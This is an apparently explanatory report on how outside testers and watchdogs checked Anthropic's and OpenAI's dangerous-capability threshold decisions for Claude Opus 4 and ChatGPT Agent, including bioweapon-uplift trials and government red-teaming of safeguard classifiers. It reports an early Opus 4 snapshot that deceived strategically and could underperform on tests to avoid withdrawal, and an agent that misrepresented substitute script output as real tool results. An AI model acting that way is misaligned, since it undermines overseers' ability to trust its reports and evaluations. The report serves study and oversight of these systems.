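# How outsiders checked AI developers' claims about dangerous-capability thresholds

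## What a threshold determination is and who checks it

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules for themselves about dangerous abilities, known as safety frameworks. In each framework, a developer lists things a model might one day be able to do, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and promises stronger protections for any model that can do them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These frameworks were voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish something similar, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it rewrote its own.

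A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer requires the stronger protections for a model. A threshold determination is the decision about whether a given model has reached that level. The developer makes this decision about its own product, shortly before it hopes to release it. Until May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had always decided that their models fell short. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the added protections because it could not show that the model didn't need them, and other developers soon made similar announcements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues that outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

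### From threat to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that covered Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow much the same steps. Staff begin with a threat model, which describes who might do harm with an AI model, by what route, and which step currently stops them. OpenAI reserves the process for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires that the route be plausible, that the ability be measurable, and that the same harm was not already possible with the tools of 2021.

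Next the company writes the threshold. The one that mattered for Claude Opus 4 is CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the High level for biology and chemistry, which applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done using 2021 tools. Anthropic's definition includes deploying the weapon and OpenAI's does not, so a model could in principle reach one threshold and not the other. Each company also has a higher level, which covers help to state weapons programmes at Anthropic (CBRN-4) and novel or fully automated threats at OpenAI (Critical).

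The companies test for these thresholds with proxies, because a direct test would mean giving the model to people such as undergraduates and seeing whether they could produce a weapon such as anthrax. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached the actual threshold. It can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by experts. Its biology questions cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Both companies have committed to testing a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, with the kind of tools an attacker would have. OpenAI treats any single round of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

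People then make the determination. At Anthropic, staff write a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They share it with the board and with a trust that oversees the company before going ahead. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI describes the determination as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider who reproduced every test score might still be unable to reproduce the decision.

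Safeguards come last. Anthropic's safeguards for the CBRN-3 threshold are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They combine classifiers that screen conversations for weapons content with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development for models at the Critical level.

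Anthropic has since changed its rules and OpenAI plans to change its own, so anyone checking a determination first has to find out which version applied. GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry and separately lists what Anthropic itself plans to do regardless of what its rivals choose. The same two officers still make the final decision. The main public document is now a risk report, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic makes its case for how dangerous its models are. OpenAI announced its planned revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after it told the public that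 a model called Astra might be at the Critical level.

### Crossed, ruled out, or neither

A company may conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, rule the threshold out by finding the model clearly below it, or be unable to show either. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model fell far enough short of the threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it, add the ASL-3 protections and test for the level above. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted "a substantial period" in which it would be unable to rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

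That period began with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections on the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. With Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them, and switched them on anyway. This is called precautionary activation. Anthropic did this partly so that it could debug the protections before it needed them, and it kept the right to remove them if later tests cleared the model. OpenAI's framework doesn't include this option. Its advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or call for more research, but OpenAI has still activated protections without determining that a model crossed the threshold.

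The third answer became the usual one because the quick tests stopped being informative. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so there was no longer a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test is not the same as making a weapon, so the scores did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the ambiguity, but the results were also ambiguous, largely because stronger models had arrived by the time the trial finished.

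The same gap appears in the UK government's testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The effect is large, and the participants were roughly the population the thresholds are about, but the result is about writing a protocol, which is still some way from producing a virus.

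Cybersecurity should be easier to settle, since a tester can run an attack against a copy of the target and see whether it works. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had placed at that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

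When a company says it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, outsiders will find the claim hard to check. High test scores are consistent with it, and low scores would show, at most, that the company had been too cautious. It is more useful to challenge the company's accompanying claims that the model is still below the next threshold and that the safeguards work.

### The outside bodies

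Two of the checkers are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. It studied more than 30 leading models in its first two years. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has no regulatory power, receives no information about how developers train their models, and keeps much of its research private. Its American counterpart, called the US AI Safety Institute until mid-2025, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department. The newspaper put the British institute's government backing at £360 million and CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million.

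The others are private. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. It also introduced the idea on which Anthropic modelled its policy, so it helped create the kind of policy it checks. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, builds tests of practical virology knowledge. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies keep their public promises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an index that grades the companies on safety, and AI Lab Watch is a website that scores them on their safety practices.

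### Five kinds of check

These bodies do five different jobs, and a clean result in one is weak evidence about the others.

Testers who measure capability give the model tasks and count how many it completes. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves much less, because someone else might have prompted the model better or given it better tools. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can greatly affect the score. In late 2024, the AI Security Institute found that the best software built around a model raised its success rate on a standard programming test by almost 40%. The institute concedes that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Outside testers can therefore disprove a developer's claim that a model is below a threshold more easily than they can confirm it. A score also doesn't establish whether the model has crossed the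 threshold, since that depends on what a novice could do with the model's help.

Safeguard testers try to get past a model's protections. A success proves that a vulnerability exists, but not that it matters. Anthropic built its ASL-3 deployment measures to limit universal jailbreaks, methods that repeatedly extract long chains of weapons information, and does not claim that the measures stop every isolated leak. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so how long a break took is more useful to know than whether one occurred. The expert effort required to get past safeguards for certain malicious requests differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. If the testers fail, the result shows only what those people could manage in the time they had.

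A reviewer of the developer's argument reads the internal risk report and judges whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, and may not run any tests. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic asks such a reviewer to comment publicly on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and whether the redactions are reasonable. It has committed to this only for models past its threshold for automated AI research, and only if the public version leaves out a lot, but its oversight trust can ask for a review at any time. A good reviewer can expose a confident conclusion that rests on too little evidence, but most of the evidence still comes from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and put the best of current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company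 only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

Graders work from what companies publish. They can ask every developer the same questions, which makes gaps easy to see, and they can show that a company released no results for a given threshold. They cannot tell whether the published results are accurate, or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones.

A watchdog can allege a breach without access to the model by arguing that the company's conduct doesn't match its framework. This can come close to proof if the rule is definite, but many of the rules are not. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to make judgment calls on what the company's policy means. Even proving a breach would not establish whether the model was dangerous.

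Checks that require private access depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI commits to outside capability testing only if it thinks a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

### The joint test of November 2024

Before any of these determinations, two government institutes had set the precedent of testing a model and publishing the results. In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave the American and British institutes limited time to test its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. The summary they published on 19 November is NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST is the US standards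 agency that housed the American institute.

The two teams ran separate tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. On the American team's 40 public hacking challenges, the new model succeeded on 32.5% and the best comparison model on 35%, a difference of one challenge. On the British team's apprentice-level hacking tasks, the new model scored 36% and the next best 29%. Only the American team published biology results. On its multiple-choice research questions, the new model performed about as well as the comparison models and, in most instances, well below human experts. When the team gave it bioinformatics tools, it sometimes beat the experts, so the results depended on the elicitation method.

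Both teams got past the safeguards they tested, and in most cases the American team did so with publicly available jailbreaks. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that the safeguard results were not enough on their own to determine the model's risks. They had measured the model against other models rather than against the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, and their summary contains no opinion on whether it had reached one.

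Six months later, developers began making the determinations that outsiders would check. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, so at launch there was no wording to compare with the others.

| Model | Date | Threshold | Company's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | CBRN-3, which requires ASL-3 protections | "Not yet determined" whether the model needs them |
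| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Treats the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | August 2025 | First CBRN level of the Frontier Safety Framework | The model has reached the early-warning level for the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Treats the model as High as a precaution |
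| Astra (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" |
| Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "Meets" the threshold |

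## Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3 protections, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for Sonnet 4 but could not do so for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with those protections as a precaution. Outsiders know how Anthropic reached these conclusions mostly from its own documents, chiefly the *System Card* (2025).

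### How Anthropic reached the decision

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, which are copies saved at different points in training. Some had gone through safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The snapshots had different strengths, so one might do better at biology and another at hacking. As a precaution, Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its capability report so that a worrying result from any of them would count. But the system card mostly gives results for the final model, so the public has not seen quite the same evidence as the people who made the decision.

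Anthropic's internal Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote the report, and a second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. The critique would be especially useful to outsiders because the second team's job was to find weaknesses in the report, but the system card has no section for it.

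The threshold at issue was CBRN-3, for which Anthropic measured a model's help against what people could have done with the tools of 2023. Anthropic published two versions of the definition that month. Under its policy, a model met the threshold only if it helped someone create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model, defines the threshold as covering help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. The second version sets a lower bar because a model could meet it by helping with acquisition alone, which is what Anthropic's main trial measured.

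Most of the tests were designed to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Proving that a model has crossed it is harder and usually requires a trial with human participants. Anthropic concentrated on ruling out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 and the level above it for both models, and did not try to prove that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3.

### The acquisition trial

The test closest to the threshold was a controlled trial with human participants. Anthropic recruited them through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, including its extended reasoning mode and research tool. Nobody gave them hints about how to use the software. Deloitte, the consulting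 firm, graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports these results as ratios to the control group's score, 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

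Anthropic's threat analysis put the acceptable level at 2.8 times or less, and the level of significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable level, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. With groups this small, that seems right. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of almost 2.9, which is above the acceptable level. That three-point difference is well within the 13-point margin Anthropic reports for each average.

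With this control group, the trial could clear a model, but it could not produce the ratio of 5 that Anthropic would have counted as significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic also gives an alternative upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, since the assisted group could score at most 75 points above the control group.

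The trial also left out getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, and Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world situations. The company relies on a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from trial scores, but the card mentions this model without describing it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the danger more starkly than the card in Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise a virus like the one behind COVID, and added that the company was not claiming to know for sure that Claude Opus 4 was risky. An outsider would need to see the modelling to judge his statement.

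### The rest of the biology evidence

The automated tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plans | 2.8 times the control group or less is acceptable | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% is evidence of a crossing | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | As for task 1 | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
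| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the bar, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three sets |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic had set as evidence that a model had crossed the capability threshold. On the weapons knowledge questions, it scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7, which scored 18, although Anthropic considers the human grading of this test unreliable. The questions with images were no longer informative because the previous model had already outscored the experts. If Anthropic had applied its criteria mechanically, the acquisition trial would have placed Opus 4 below the threshold and the first virology task would have placed it above. Anthropic had to decide how much to trust each test, and the card does not explain how it weighed them.

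Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models, with and without their refusal training. They wrote a report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, but the exercise had no pass mark. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the acquisition process. Sonnet 4 showed smaller improvements, which they did not think would increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before.

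These judgements probably deserve more weight than the quick tests, because the specialists could follow up on a wrong answer and see whether it mattered. But the public sees only Anthropic's summary of them, not the reports. Much of the evidence also depends on Deloitte, which Anthropic hired to grade the acquisition trial, question the models, write the weapons knowledge questions, help build the virology tasks and advise on the threat model. If Deloitte is wrong about what makes weapons hard to acquire, several of the results could be wrong for the same reason.

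CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but the published case is nearly all about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on risk analysis by the British and American institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, but it gives only high-level measures and guidance to Anthropic, which doesn't publish the results.

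Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but the evidence it published for this is fairly thin:

- One outside expert spent two days with helpful-only snapshots and found that Opus 4 was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, with some useful help in at least one place.
- On six computational biology tasks, the models fell clearly short on four. On the other two, a substantial share of answers beat the lower bar, and Anthropic found that models could get high scores on some tasks by looking up answers.
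- On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. Nobody had yet measured how human experts do on them, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

This evidence suggests that Opus 4 was not a big advance on Sonnet 3.7 in advanced biology. It does not show whether both models were far from the threshold, and Anthropic described its work on threat models at this level as preliminary.

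Anthropic has since corrected the card, but the card's changelog lists only one set of wrong figures, for a coding test unrelated to weapons, and omits a correction to a biology test. Anthropic disclosed that correction in a footnote to its *System Card Addendum* (2025), published that August with an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1. The company wrote that the original card had two sets of wrong scores for a test of whether models could get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The original card had offered an explanation for a drop in one of those scores. The error probably made no difference to the ruling, because no model completed the test.

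The same addendum shows that three months had not settled the main question. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as a precaution too.

### What the government testers did

The American and British institutes tested Opus 4 together before its release, as they had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet the previous autumn. They published a summary with scores after the earlier test, but the Opus 4 system card has only two short paragraphs on their work, which name the institutes and the areas they covered (weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy) and give no findings. Anthropic said it would also send both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capability report. They were therefore better placed than any other outsider to judge whether Anthropic's determination was sound, but the card does not report whether they agreed with it.

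Anthropic was more forthcoming about the safeguards. In September it published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes how the two institutes attacked the ASL-3 classifiers. Anthropic gave them early versions of the classifiers and several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers also had design documents, detailed content rules and the classifiers' live scores, so they could see how close an attack had come to working. At critical points, the teams were in touch daily.

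The testers found various weaknesses before and after release, including some universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of these, but restructured its safeguards in response to one attack that had exposed a whole class of weaknesses. When the company wrote its account, it was still using the most recent jailbreak to improve its defences.

Outside testing changed what Anthropic built, and the deep access probably helped. The effect on people using Opus 4 is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't say how much time or skill the attacks took or when the redesign happened. It could have come before the release or well after it. Anthropic's two accounts of Opus 4.1 are also hard to reconcile. In the August addendum, it wrote that it had conducted no new government evaluations before releasing that model. In September, it included Opus 4.1 among the models on which the institutes had tested the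 classifiers before release. Both statements can be true if the addendum covered only capability tests.

Documents alone would not have revealed these weaknesses, and they leave a lot of room for judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's policy requires protections that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. The report rejects stricter readings, which would require the company to guard against every route or stop every attack, as disproportionate. Its interpretation depends on the assumption that a novice would need dozens of exchanges with the model over weeks or months.

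That reading of the standard is reasonable, since no safeguard stops everything. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. It kept the details of its threat models internal, along with its account of how the protections work when another company hosts the model.

### Apollo Research's advice

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release it or even deploy it inside the company, although it didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through deception. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for deception, so the finding could not trigger ASL-3.

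Anthropic printed the advice in the system card and wrote that the findings largely matched its own observations. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet addressed when Apollo ran the tests. It also noted that Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal at any cost in most of the scenarios. Even so, it called the increase over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

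An outside body had found the problem, but Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model. It relied only on its own audits to conclude that the behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other released models. METR later reviewed Anthropic's case about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.

Apollo's work bears on the weapons tests because it found that the early snapshot could deliberately do badly on a test if it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. If a model did this during the biology tests, its low scores would not show that it lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reviewed samples of the transcripts and found no sign of such reasoning. On one biology test, a helpful-only version planned to give less detail for reasons of harmlessness in about 2% of transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that this check is limited because the reasoning a model writes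 out may not reflect how it actually reached its answer.

### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

On the day of the release, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of dropping a promise. It said Anthropic had committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and argued that the company was now releasing a model under ASL-3 with a policy that did not publicly define ASL-4.

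An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the safety levels meant. After the article came out, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded in an update that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which Anthropic was supposed to define before it trained an ASL-3 model.

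The policy supports part of each side's case. Anthropic had defined CBRN-4 and tested Opus 4 against it, so Obsolete's first claim was too strong. But in the 2025 policy, ASL-4 is the name for a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had hardly described them. For CBRN-4, it wrote only that it planned to add more information in a future update. A reader in May 2025 could learn when ASL-4 protections would be required, but not what they would be. The numbering is also confusing. The AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches if it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, requires only ASL-3 security, plus a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

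One possible defence is that the promise did not yet apply. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so perhaps it had not "reached" ASL-3.

But if a precautionary activation doesn't count, a company can put off the duty for as long as it stays undecided, and Anthropic had expected to stay undecided for a long time.

Anthropic discussed the dropped commitment in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, but didn't flag the change on the page itself. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its policy at any time, because the board must approve changes after consulting the oversight trust. These checks are still internal, and as Perrigo pointed out, the company alone judges whether it has complied, and the only outside penalty for a breach is damage to its reputation.

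The gap mattered for Opus 4 only if Anthropic was wrong to rule out CBRN-4. It mattered more for later models, because outsiders would have no standard written in advance to hold the company to.

### The narrowed security standard

The other dispute was about who might steal the model's weights. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its log of policy updates. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

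Anthropic defines the risk from "sophisticated insiders" by access rather than skill, which makes the word "sophisticated" misleading. The definition covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release. Anthropic had not said how many employees the change covered or what counted as a system that processes weights, and Greenblatt suspected that it could cover a large share of the technical staff. The change might also weaken the defence against outsiders. Under the standard, Anthropic still promised strong protection against organised criminals, but criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the company's security doesn't have to stop an employee from stealing the weights, it is hard to see how the company can be sure of stopping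 a criminal with the same access.

Greenblatt was also suspicious of the timing. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Greenblatt reasoned that Anthropic had little reason to weaken the standard if its security already met it, so it might have been violating its policy before the change. Greenblatt also offered some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it might have made its decision about Opus 4 only after the revision. Greenblatt didn't think the immediate danger was great, and considered other companies' security commitments worse.

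According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's justification was that theft of the model's weights adds little to the risk from amateurs with weapons. Greenblatt replied that someone might steal the weights for another reason, such as their commercial value, and that the weights could then spread widely. This seems a fair point, since a stolen copy would lack the classifiers Anthropic relied on to stop misuse.

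Although the standard no longer covered insiders, Anthropic still protected the weights against them. Employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. About 5.2% of the staff worked on security or related jobs, just within the 5 to 10% anticipated in the standard.

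Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a look back published in 2026, that the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible". When it activated the protections, the narrowed version of the security standard was in force. To check whether Anthropic had also met the earlier version, an outsider would need to know how many employees could request access to the weights, what the auditors found, and the date Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3. Anthropic's reports on the launch don't include this information.

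## ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's first High rating for biology, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, for the first time with any model, and switched on the safeguards that go with the rating.

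That wording doesn't quite match the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is about whether a model helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The card leaves out that comparison and refers to severe harm, which is harder to establish. A company could lack definitive evidence of severe harm and still have good evidence that its model helps people make a known agent, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was conceding.

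The rating also covers chemistry, but the card includes no separate chemical tests. OpenAI applies its biology results to the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

### A rating announced in advance

In its April 2025 system card for o3, an earlier reasoning model, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. Its Safety Advisory Group placed o3 itself below High.

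On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach High. The next day, Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. OpenAI's post conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons, and said the company had already added early versions of the new safeguards to o3 and other models.

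### The automated tests

OpenAI ran the same four automated biology tests on o3 in April and on ChatGPT Agent in July. Where OpenAI specifies which version it tested, the results below are for the version without refusal training.

| Test | Human baseline | o3, April | ChatGPT Agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
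| 350 virology questions with images | 40% on average | Above the baseline | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the expert consensus | 43% with web browsing | Highest of the models compared, but below 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the expert consensus | Between the two | Between the two |

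These scores don't explain why the rating changed, and the results on the protocol questions even seem inconsistent with the change. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 had narrowly beaten the median expert, and rated it below High. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove answers that a model could look up, which lowered o3's score. ChatGPT Agent scored highest on the revised test but still below the median expert, and OpenAI treated it as High.

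An outsider also can't tell which scores would have worried OpenAI. The card gives human baselines for most of the biology tests, but doesn't identify any of these baselines as one of the indicative thresholds OpenAI sets in advance.

### What the outside experts found

The human testers found more of a difference between ChatGPT Agent and o3. Eight members of SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, used a version of the agent without refusal training. They found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that didn't benefit much from gathering and comparing sources, and better on tasks that did. They thought this gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

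The tests used few questions. On ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which somewhat favoured the agent. ChatGPT Agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions chosen the same way.

The product also seemed to change while SecureBio was testing it. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, rather than working through a long chain of searches and code, and it scored below o3 on two other sets of questions. SecureBio reached the model through the ChatGPT website, so its results depended on whatever OpenAI was running there that day. The low scores are probably due more to the test conditions than to the model.

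Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that a user could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one session more easily than with earlier models, and they thought this offered a clearer path to harm. But the agent was unreliable. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as the tool's results.

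OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent without safeguards. They rated its answers to knowledge questions as equivalent to a subject-matter expert's, but it did worse when it had to carry out tasks itself. They thought it could be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts considered the real threat to be a resourceful, persistent novice.

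This is the closest the published evidence comes to showing whether the model reached the threshold, and it is the opinion of seven people after about an afternoon with the model. It supports a precautionary rating reasonably well but would not have supported a firm finding either way.

To assess whether the agent reached the Critical level, OpenAI relied on specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor. They tried to get a version of the agent without safeguards to help design new biological threats, and rated none of the sessions as Critical. They found it could summarise the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

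### The quiz for novices

OpenAI also ran a controlled study with novices, but left the product's safeguards on. The participants were contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering fields other than biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. OpenAI graded the answers with a rubric that gave partial credit.

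| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). It then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and found no sign that it was (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). In such a test, p-values this close to 1 are decent evidence that the true effect was smaller than 0.6.

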